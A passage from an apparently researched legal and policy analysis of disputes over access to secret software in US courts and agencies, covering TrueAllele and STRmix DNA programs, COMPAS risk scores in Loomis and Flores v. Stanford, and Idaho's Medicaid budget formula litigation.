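No general review of convictions followed. On 1 September 2017, before the unsealing, the Legal Aid Society and the Federal Defenders of New York had asked the state inspector general to investigate thousands of cases that relied on FST or another disputed DNA technique. The inspector general had no power over the courts, Pacific Standard noted in *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, but a finding against the laboratory could have led many defendants to challenge their convictions.

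The DNA subcommittee that had recommended FST found no merit in the complaints about the laboratory's science, and an accreditation board called the allegations unfounded. On 20 February 2018 the inspector general declined to open an investigation, in a letter that gave no reasons. Esther Suarez and Stephanie Davis Elson, prosecutors in Corey Pickett's case, reproduce the letter in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration* (2021). These decisions left each defendant to show that FST had mattered in their own case, and defendants could not learn from the re-test whether the function had dropped a locus from their sample.

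Disclosure had more effect on arguments about other programs. The Legal Aid Society cited FST as a warning to the New Jersey judges when Pickett sought TrueAllele's code. After he won, Suarez and Elson asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing had revealed the function and that FST remained valid.

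## TrueAllele and the dispute over the terms of inspection

When a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Corey Pickett in February 2021, eighteen courts had refused to let defendants independently examine TrueAllele's source code. Those courts mostly considered whether a defendant needs the code at all. In Pickett's case, the prosecution had offered to show the code to his expert, and much of the argument was about the conditions for viewing it.

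### Why other courts refused

In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), Pennsylvania's Superior Court set the pattern for later rulings. It held that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code, cited two peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele, and worried that disclosure would hurt the program's maker, Cybergenetics, in the market. New Jersey's Appellate Division later observed that Mark Perlin, who invented TrueAllele and founded Cybergenetics, was an author of both studies.

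The California case *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) was decided on the trade-secret privilege. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 killing in Long Beach, based partly on a TrueAllele result. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code and excluded the result when Perlin refused. The Court of Appeal reversed because Chubbs had not shown specifically why he needed the code to test the program's reliability.

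That burden is hard to meet for someone who has never seen the code. Minnesota's Supreme Court had accepted a driver's evidence about other machines as enough to meet a lighter burden. Pickett's lawyers took a similar approach, relying on faults in other DNA programs.

Later courts relied heavily on *Foley*. The New Jersey judges called the resulting line of cases a "house of cards" because none of those courts had considered whether TrueAllele's code correctly implements its published method.

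### What Pickett had to show

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Ordinary DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from a ski mask. The gun samples did not meet the criteria for that method, so the DNA link between Pickett and the revolver depended on TrueAllele.

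New Jersey then used the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific technique to have "general acceptance" in its field. Perlin testified for two days in 2019, and the defence asked for the code before cross-examining him. The trial judge refused in June 2020. The Appellate Division reversed, holding that a defendant facing novel DNA software of this kind may have the code and related documents, under a protective order, once he shows a particularised need. A judge deciding whether he has done so must consider four factors:

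1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports it;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what safeguards, such as a protective order, can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. any other relevant facts peculiar to the case.

Pickett met the first requirement, evidence supporting the request, by submitting a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, who had found an undisclosed function in New York City's DNA software. A year earlier, the same court had set aside an order to disclose a ballistics program's algorithms because the defendant in that case had put nothing concrete in the record.

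The request was also detailed. It covered the code and its design documents, third-party libraries, crashes and false inclusions in the validation studies, and any error reports or corrections from the testing in Pickett's case. On the fourth factor, the judges noted that there is no correct likelihood ratio to check results against.

### The terms on offer

The two sides negotiated for months over a protective order. Their opening positions were far apart:

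| | Cybergenetics | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Time and place of the company's choosing, under supervision and constant video recording | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and handed to the company afterwards | Notes, extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Running the code | Not allowed | Any software the review requires |
| Who may not inspect | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | Developers of competing software, and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in it |
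| Leaks | Expert liable for all consequences, with an automatic $1,000,000 payment | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |

Cybergenetics later gave up its claim to the expert's notes, and the prosecution offered its own office for the inspection. But the prosecution still wanted the automatic payment, even for negligent handling, and $3 million in liability insurance. Adams doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability. He also objected to a ban on email, which would have kept him from consulting biologists and statisticians about what he was reading.

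Perlin estimated that a person could read ten lines of the code an hour. At that speed, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. He meant to show that reading the code was impractical, but the judges concluded from his estimate that viewing it with a pen and paper, under the company's terms, could not be a meaningful review.

Defence lawyers dispute the estimate, and it assumes that an expert reads every line in order. An expert who could run the program could feed it a difficult sample, follow the calculation, and concentrate on the code that handles that sample, but the company's terms did not allow any of this.

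The judges compared those terms with a model order that federal courts in northern California use in patent cases. The model order imposes no automatic payment and lets experts print parts of the code. The judges left the details of Pickett's order to the trial judge.

A few weeks later, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered disclosure to Lafon Ellis. TrueAllele had linked his DNA to a handgun left in a car. Both defence teams were initially told that they would get a read-only iPad and could take only handwritten notes, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*. They later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

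### Reading against testing

In Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, Perlin says "Lawyers read, scientists test" and compares source code to a car's blueprints, which reveal less about the car than a test drive. The state made a stronger claim when it asked New Jersey's Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in the *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that blind review of source code had never found an error in this type of DNA software.

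Much of this dispute concerns STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The Appellate Division wrote that STRmix's makers were forced to reveal its code in 2015, and that independent analysts who reviewed it found false results in sixty Australian cases.

The developers of STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal two weeks after the ruling. They said laboratory analysts had noticed the fault while using the program. Queensland reissued 24 statements, some with minor changes to the likelihood ratio, before any of those cases reached court. The developers are right about how the fault was found. The Appellate Division itself concedes, much later in its opinion, that testing first detected STRmix's errors. STRmix was therefore a poor example of a successful code review. The judges' other example, New York's DNA software, was sounder because reading its code had revealed what the undisclosed function did.

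STRmix's developers listed 14 coding errors found after its release. Three came to light through unusual results in use. The developers or a user found the other 11 by recalculating the program's intermediate results separately and comparing the answers. A defence expert who sees only the final likelihood ratio cannot check the intermediate results this way.

Outsiders had inspected STRmix's code three times without finding an error that affected its performance, though some errors were present at the time. This is good evidence that people can miss real faults when they read code. Both software houses that examined New Jersey's breath-test machine also missed real faults.

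The defence experts' main argument is that tests miss faults that arise only in unusual samples. TrueAllele works in two stages. It infers the possible DNA profiles in a mixture, then compares them with the suspect's. In a 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory, Perlin and his colleagues took 100 inferred profiles and compared each with 10,000 random people. The resulting million comparisons say a good deal about the second stage. But they came from at most 100 mixtures, and a fault in the first stage would appear only if one of those mixtures triggered it. If a fault affected one mixture in 200, a study of 100 mixtures would miss it about 61 percent of the time:

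`(1 - 1/200)^100 = 0.61`

A larger study narrows this gap, provided somebody notices when a result is wrong. Perlin's and STRmix's arguments are strongest against reading the code without testing it. They are not reasons to make an expert choose between the two, and reading and testing both helped reveal New York's undisclosed function.

### Five other programs and the Anderson gun

The strongest answer to demands for TrueAllele's code came in a federal case in Pennsylvania. Police had found a handgun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and the state laboratory could not interpret the DNA mixture on the gun. TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson. The trial court admitted the result in *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023), and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026).

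Cybergenetics had run the same DNA data through five publicly available programs. Perlin gives the results in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*:

| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

All five supported a match to Anderson. This is good evidence that the match did not come from a bug unique to TrueAllele, since other people wrote the other programs. Bove went further and described all five ratios as similar to TrueAllele's, but only the last two were. The highest ratio is about ten billion times the lowest, largely because the first three programs don't account for how strongly each allele shows up in the sample.

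The difference could matter to a jury. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 1,710 would raise them to 1.71 to 1, a probability of about 63 percent, while a ratio of 11.5 trillion would raise them to 11.5 billion to 1. The comparison supports the direction of TrueAllele's result much better than its size.

Perlin also testified that only one person in 146 trillion would match as strongly as Anderson. Brann ruled that this was not an error rate for the method, because it concerned only one defendant's result and did not show how often TrueAllele wrongly matches people. He relied on the Virginia study for the error rate instead. Bove still cited the 146 trillion figure when he described the program's error rates as low.

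Anderson's lawyers did not get the code, but they received the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. Of the five levels of access, they had documents and testing but no expert inspection. Perlin writes that they tested nothing, which weakened their claim that they needed more access.

The Third Circuit and the New Jersey judges also asked different legal questions. Under the federal *Daubert* standard, Bove had to decide whether the method could be tested, and he refused to authorise "a fishing expedition" through the code. When deciding whether the method was generally accepted, he counted only specialists in forensic DNA identification, whereas the New Jersey judges had also counted computer scientists, who expect the code to be reviewed.

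The other rules Bove cited require prosecutors to disclose evidence that the prosecution team holds, but Cybergenetics kept the source code to itself.

Most courts have sided with the company. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that courts have admitted TrueAllele evidence after a challenge more than fifty times, and that nine appellate rulings on its reliability have all been in its favour.

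### What the code reviews produced

Nobody has published findings from a review of TrueAllele's code. Defence experts did examine it in the Ellis case, in which the defendant pleaded guilty. Perlin says they had it for a week. At the reading speed he estimates, one person would get through about 400 lines in a 40-hour week, less than a quarter of one percent of the program.

One of those experts later testified for Anderson but did not identify a specific fault in TrueAllele from the earlier review. Bove took this as a further sign that the demand for the whole code lacked merit. The lack of a specific fault is weak evidence that the code is sound, because the expert had wanted more access than the court in Ellis's case allowed, and the protective order in that case still applied. Anderson's lawyers could have asked for relief from the order but did not.

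On 2 March 2021, the Appellate Division declined to reconsider its ruling in Pickett's case. Two days later, New Jersey's Supreme Court put the ruling on hold so that prosecutors could seek permission to appeal. No published decision appears to show whether Pickett's expert ever received the code, whether a judge ruled on TrueAllele's reliability, or how the murder charge ended.

Within a month of the ruling, defence lawyers in a child-pornography case had cited it in two requests for unrelated software. The Attorney General of New Jersey gave those requests as a reason for the Supreme Court to step in.

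### STRmix in State v. Caneiro

In 2023, New Jersey replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test modelled on *Daubert*. STRmix faced its first full challenge in the state under the new test, in the case of Paul Caneiro, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering four relatives in 2018. The hearing ran through November and December 2024.

The prosecution relied mainly on the volume of testing. Its written summation, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office, 2025), reports that 89 laboratory systems used STRmix. One study pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and made more than 28 million comparisons with people who had not contributed to them. A fault affecting one mixture in 200 would almost certainly arise somewhere in a set that size, but it could go unnoticed because a moderately distorted likelihood ratio can still support the correct conclusion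 about whether someone contributed.

By then STRmix had 15 known coding errors. John Buckleton, one of its developers, testified that he had no evidence that the program had ever produced a large false inclusion. The defence called Adams and Mats Heimdahl, among others, and criticised the software's documentation and the developers' role in the published studies. Prosecutors replied that most of the defence experts had never tried STRmix, and that Heimdahl had misdescribed the program's errors to the judges in Pickett's case.

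In March 2025, Lemieux (2025) denied the motion to exclude the evidence in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*. He concluded in a 212-page opinion that the program "appears to work very well", according to NBC News' *N.J. judge allows use of powerful DNA tool in quadruple murder trial*.

This decision concerned whether a jury could hear the evidence, and a trial judge had no power to overturn *Pickett* on access to code. Access was also less contentious with STRmix, whose developers let defence experts see the code under a non-disclosure agreement. They have never claimed trade-secret protection in court, according to Forensic Magazine, and the program is now the most widely used of its kind in the United States. Its wide use weakens the argument that controlled disclosure would ruin a company in this market.

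### The argument for abolishing the privilege

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, made the fullest case against the trade-secret privilege in criminal trials in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argues that the privilege has little history in criminal cases and treats *Chubbs* as a turning point. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's information unfairly, she writes, and a defendant who examines the evidence against him is not doing that. She argues that protective orders already guard against leaks, while the privilege also requires a defendant to prove that he needs material he has not seen.

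Software owners reply that a court can punish someone who violates a protective order by leaking code, but cannot undo the leak. Perlin says competitors would pay for TrueAllele's code, and some of the few experts qualified to read it may work on similar programs. Prosecutors add that requiring defendants to show need stops their lawyers from demanding code on the mere chance of finding something, and that defendants can test the software without seeing the code.

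The concern about leaks is legitimate, but it is a reason to limit who inspects the code and how. Both sides in *Pickett* were willing to exclude people with an interest in competing products, and the Attorney General's lawyer conceded at argument that disclosure would not prejudice the state. The point about need is stronger, because even without the privilege, a judge would have to decide whether the code was relevant enough to order its disclosure.

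Abolishing the privilege might therefore have helped Chubbs, who lost because of it, but not Anderson. Bove refused Anderson the code because the evidence was reliable enough without it, and did not rely on the privilege.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have ended the privilege in criminal cases and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set testing standards for forensic software. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2024. Congress passed none of them, and the 2024 bill lapsed in January 2025.

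## Sentencing and parole risk scores, and Idaho's statute

Corey Pickett wanted TrueAllele's code so that his lawyers could cross-examine an expert at trial, but the software in Eric Loomis's case was used at sentencing. Loomis pleaded guilty in La Crosse, Wisconsin, to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the shooting charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing. The judge also had a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

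### What Loomis saw

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. The program uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new offence and a new violent offence. Loomis scored high on all three.

The scores compare a person with a group, as a car insurer does. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have no violent offence.

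Loomis's report listed 21 questions about his record, with his answers. He had 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. The report did not show how much each answer counted, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret.

The *Loomis* opinion records Northpointe's claim that COMPAS is a trade secret but does not rule on it. Loomis had asked for a new sentencing hearing without the score. The court refused, so his sentence stood and he still had no access to COMPAS. Chan (2024), in *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*, overstates the ruling by writing that the court found COMPAS to be a protected trade secret and refused Loomis access to it.

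### He could check his answers

Loomis relied on earlier cases in which judges had sentenced people using reports the defendants could not see. Due process gives a defendant the chance to deny or explain such information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had the same report as the judge, so he could correct wrong answers and argue that other facts made the score inaccurate.

This protects a defendant against a clerical error, such as someone else's arrest on his record. It does not reveal how the program weights the answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program multiplies three of Loomis's answers by fixed weights and adds the results:

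| Points per arrest | Points per probation charge | Points per parole return | Loomis's total | Total for someone with 12 arrests and no supervision failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 + 4 + 5 = 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 + 16 + 5 = 21 | 0 |

Both formulas give Loomis a score of 21. He could confirm every answer and still not know whether his arrests had counted at all, so he could not argue that they counted too much. One person's answers and total score give only one equation, which is not enough to determine several unknown weights.

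Both sides had the COMPAS report, but it could not settle their dispute about how the program used gender. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court upheld the use of gender because it improved accuracy, without establishing which account was right.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and received few answers. The court had also turned down a brief from Northpointe on COMPAS's history and accuracy, over her objection.

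Loomis could not rely on the tests of scientific evidence that Pickett and others had used, because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The court therefore did not consider his argument that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* standard.

### The score was not decisive

At sentencing, the trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. At a later hearing, he said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that he had given the score little or no weight.

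Loomis's lawyer made that finding easier by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge gave his assurance only after Loomis had attacked the score, and nobody could test that assurance. The judge also said the score reinforced what he already thought of Loomis's record. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so treating the score as further support partly counted the same evidence twice.

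The court barred judges in future cases from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may still consider it when deciding whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, though this is nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison them when the options are prison and probation. When judges do consider the score, it must not be the deciding factor, and other factors must independently support the sentence.

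### Judges would receive warnings

The court also required written warnings in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. They must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of scoring secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
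- nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Loomis's case gives little reason to expect warnings to work. His report warned against using the scores to choose between prison and probation or to set the length of a sentence. The judge cited the score anyway when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court then treated the warning as proof that the judge had known the program's limits.

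Even a judge who takes the warnings seriously cannot know how far to discount a particular score. The studies before the court disagreed on whether COMPAS worked. New York's study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, and another in 2010 found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any score they considered, but the majority did not require this.

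Northpointe's owner, equivant, and its critic ProPublica describe the ruling differently. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents it as unanimous approval of COMPAS in sentencing, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasises the warnings. In 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### What outsiders learned without access

In May 2016, two months before the ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters didn't need access to the formula because they compared the scores with defendants' later criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with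 28 percent of black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. It said that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a high score meant the same thing for both.

Both findings can be true at once if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. An invented example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
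| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Others rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 17% |

A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the program gives one to 60 percent of reoffenders in each. Yet people in Group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as those in the other group. Reading the code would not settle which measure matters more, because that is a question about fairness. ProPublica therefore established something important about COMPAS's results that the code alone would not have shown.

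But neither side's figures could show how COMPAS had used a particular person's answers, which was Loomis's complaint. Both sets of figures also relied on recorded offences, which depend on policing as well as on what people do.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, tried to work out the COMPAS formula. A researcher with both the questionnaire answers and the scores for thousands of cases can infer weights that a single case would not reveal, but the Broward data lacked many of the answers. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin and her colleagues inferred that the score fell with age along a curve, whereas ProPublica's statistical model had assumed a straight line. That cast doubt on part of ProPublica's analysis of race, but it remained an inference. Rudin said in a 2019 talk that her group was trying to set bounds on how much COMPAS relied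 on different inputs. A federal court later described the attempts to uncover the formula as unsuccessful.

### Rudin and the New York parole case

That court was considering whether to let Rudin see the real formula. Carlos Flores and other New Yorkers had received life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes they committed before they were 18. They sued the state's parole commissioners in 2018, arguing that the board denied them a meaningful chance of release. They also argued that COMPAS might count youth against them. State rules require the board to consider COMPAS scores and to explain any departure from them when it refuses release.

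In *Flores v. Stanford*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Northpointe's earlier disclosures had confirmed that age was an input but did not show how much it mattered. Loomis had faced the same gap, but this court treated it as a reason to order more disclosure. In February 2021, Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy required Northpointe to produce the regression models behind its general and violent recidivism scales. She also required the "norm group" data, records of offenders from several jurisdictions that Northpointe used to build the models and convert raw scores into the ones commissioners see.

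The plaintiffs had an easier legal route than Loomis because a party to a federal civil case can demand material relevant to its claims, subject to the usual weighing of need against secrecy. This standard is less demanding than New Jersey's test of particularised need.

Under the protective order, only eight named lawyers could read the material. The plaintiffs could not, and nobody could file its contents publicly. An expert needed Northpointe's consent or a court ruling to see it. The lawyers chose Rudin, who had publicly said the company should be put out of business. Northpointe refused, saying her access would threaten its "very existence".

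McCarthy overruled the objection in September 2021. The judge reasoned that Rudin had never worked for a competitor, and that her belief that the formula should be public did not show she would break an oath to keep it secret. The judge also answered the common argument that a court cannot undo a leak, writing that the harm to Northpointe would be financial and that an injunction or damages could usually remedy it.

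Rudin was to receive everything on paper, without copying, scanning or "manipulating" it, and to destroy her notes afterwards. These were minimum terms for a further order that the parties still had to draft. They suited inspection of the models better than inspection of the data. A regression model is usually a short list of inputs and weights, so a statistician could read from the page how age affects the score. Checking whether the norm data was appropriate for people convicted as children would normally mean running calculations on thousands of records, which is impractical on paper.

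### What came of the disclosure

Rudin's review has produced no public finding. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed eight months after McCarthy's ruling, still calls COMPAS a "black box". It alleges that the program sometimes treats youth as an aggravating factor "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet state from direct knowledge. The wording does not show whether Rudin found anything, because the protective order barred the plaintiffs' lawyers from publishing the contents.

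Most of the original plaintiffs were also unlikely to benefit from disclosure. Only one, L'Mani Delima, had a high score on the scales in question. He was convicted at 13, had been refused parole three times by the age of 26, and was no longer a named plaintiff by 2022. The board had refused Flores parole ten times although his COMPAS scores were low. It refused Lawrence Bartley in 2017 while praising his "overall low COMPAS score", then released him seven months later on much the same record. The obstacle for Flores and Bartley was the commissioners' view of the original crime, which no formula would have explained. Both men left prison in 2018, before Northpointe had to produce its models.

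In February 2023, the court ordered both sides to discuss settlement and declined for the time being to let the case proceed as a class action. The two sides were in mediation that May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, which still lists the case as ongoing.

### Idaho's pretrial law

In 2019, Idaho passed a law that gives the public inspection rights without a lawsuit. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code covers tools that score defendants to guide decisions about bail and pretrial release. The records and data used to build or validate such a tool must be "open to public inspection, auditing, and testing". If the court in a criminal case considered a defendant's score, a party to the case may also review all the calculations and data behind it. Builders and users may not "assert trade secret or other intellectual property protections" to block discovery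 of the materials used to build or validate the tool.

As written, Idaho's statute goes much further than *Flores*. Anyone may inspect the materials without a live case, a showing of need or a protective order, and a defendant can see the calculation that Loomis could not. Opening the data does raise a privacy problem that the New York order avoided, because the records used to build a risk score describe real offenders.

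The law does not cover sentencing or parole, so it would not have helped Loomis or Flores even if they had lived in Idaho. It is unclear whether any defendant or researcher has used it.

California adopted a related law in 2019, Senate Bill 36, which instead requires agencies that use pretrial risk tools to validate them regularly and publish each tool's questions, scoring and weights. Defendants can therefore see the weights without requesting them, though again only for decisions made before trial.

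## Medicaid home-care cuts and teacher dismissals

Seven years before Idaho opened its pretrial risk tools to inspection, a federal judge stopped the state from using a secret formula to cut disabled adults' care budgets. The plaintiffs relied on procedural due process, the constitutional rule that the state must give people a fair chance to show that a decision is wrong before taking away a benefit or a job. Teachers in Houston later used the same rule to challenge a secret performance score. Home-care recipients in Arkansas challenged a formula similar to Idaho's but won on different grounds.

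### When the state must explain itself

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes a benefit that someone already qualifies for and a job that an employer cannot end at will.

Judges decide how much process a person is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the present procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Secrecy matters most to the risk of mistakes, because a person who cannot see how a program reached a number cannot point out an error in it, and a hearing then does little good.

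This gave the plaintiffs an advantage over Corey Pickett, who had to show a particularised need for TrueAllele's code. In their cases, the state was taking something away and had to give its reasons. A court also didn't have to force a private owner to disclose its code, because it could stop the government from using the program instead.

### Idaho's budget formula

Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, lets disabled adults in Idaho receive care at home instead of in an institution. The state's Department of Health and Welfare sets each person a yearly budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how. An assessor interviews the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and ticks boxes on a form of about six pages. The assessor then enters the answers into a program that starts from a fixed sum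 and adds or subtracts dollars for each answer. For one woman, K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 began with the starting sum, a deduction for her age and an addition for her living situation:

`$24,476.75 - $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94`

Other answers then moved the total up or down. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it does not explain why K.C.'s age should cost her $3,190.68. According to the ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represented the recipients, the Medicaid programme called the source of the dollar amounts a trade secret when the recipients' lawyers asked about it. The department had built the formula itself, as New York City's laboratory had built its DNA software.

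The recipients sued in January 2012. They said in their complaint, which Courthouse News Service quoted, that the formula had cut budgets by as much as 42 percent. Within weeks, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled from the bench that the state had to disclose how it calculated the budgets.

The Associated Press (2016) reported that the department backed away from its trade-secret claim and offered to show the information to the 12 people then suing if they kept it confidential, but the plaintiffs refused. About 3,600 people were in the programme, so a confidential deal would have left nearly all of them unable to check their own budgets.

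Winmill's injunction restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets, and he later extended it to everyone in the programme. The order barred new cuts until the department had sent court-approved notices and let recipients copy the documents behind their budgets. On appeal, the state argued that a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction and found the state's notice inadequate because it left out the reason a budget had fallen.

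The recipients had started by asking for an explanation. In a partial settlement, the two sides then agreed that recipients and the public could inspect and copy the department's budget methods, models and tools, including future ones. The department could withhold only identifying details and legally privileged material.

### What disclosure showed about the data

The department had built its formula from records of past recipients, but most of those records were unusable:

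| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Records collected from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Left after removal of plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Records the software could use | 733 |

In 643 records, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems. Another record listed one person's budget as $24 million. Only about a fifth of the original records were used to create the formula. Winmill put the share discarded at 66 percent, apparently counting from the 2,200 records left after the first round of removals.

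The state's own analyst, Derrick Snow, gave most of these figures in sworn testimony. The department had not asked why the software rejected 265 of the records it had loaded. Snow and the plaintiffs' expert agreed on a later analysis, which traced the rejections to missing answers from the needs assessments.

The department replied that the final sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. A large sample makes it less likely that the 733 people were unusual by chance, but the missing records could still have differed from the rest. Snow himself had found that the area around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he blamed on a change in record-keeping there. If care cost more in that area, the formula would set budgets too low for its residents, and adding records from elsewhere would not fix this.

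Winmill inferred from the known errors that there were probably unknown ones too. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much money any recipient lost. The department's own estimates are better evidence of harm. They suggested that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of recipients too little for their needs. Earlier, when staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of them. People with the strongest complaints were probably the most likely to ask for reconsideration, so that figure is weak evidence about everyone else.

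The department pointed out that the average recipient spent less than the budget allowed. But hundreds of people could still have had budgets that were too small, and the department had never counted them. A manager testified that the department had planned to test the formula regularly until lawyers advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit.

### Why access to the formula was not enough

Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily. He did not decide how to repair it, because the two sides' experts disagreed. He gave the department 90 days to submit four plans:

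1. to let recipients see the scoring in their assessment and use it in an appeal;
2. to find every recipient a competent helper before confirming a cut;
3. to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that staff used when deciding whether to raise a budget;
4. to improve the formula and test it regularly.

The assessment caused a second dispute over secrecy. Assessors recorded a person's abilities and behaviour in the Scales of Independent Behavior, a booklet of about 20 pages. They copied the points onto worksheets by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Recipients could look at the booklet but not copy it, and the department kept it out of appeal hearings. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost it money and let people rehearse their answers. Winmill thought a protective order limited to the scoring pages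 would address most of these concerns.

The plan for helpers addressed a problem that disclosure could not solve. Almost 39 percent of recipients had no legal guardian or conservator. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for recipients, testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice and that hearings alone took two to four hours.

Inspecting the formula was also expensive. Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years of the case, including fees for work to understand the budget tool.

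### Idaho's search for a replacement

The parties settled the rest of the class's claims, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget system and aimed to finish it in two years. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) calls the time until then the "bridge period". During this period, each budget stays at the highest level the person has received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

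The department chose a new assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. An assessor scores 49 areas of daily life from 0 to 4 on the type of help a person needs, how often they need it and how long it takes. In late 2021, the recipients' lawyers asked to make the user's manual available to people facing a cut. The manual's publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused, although it was selling the manual on its website.

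Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled on the manual in *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (2023). The department had offered to send recipients all their ratings, the scoring key and an explanation of the budget calculation. Dale thought they might still need the manual because it set out what assessors should consider before choosing a rating. Someone rated 1 for help with meeting people in the community could not tell from the rating whether the assessor had considered the right things.

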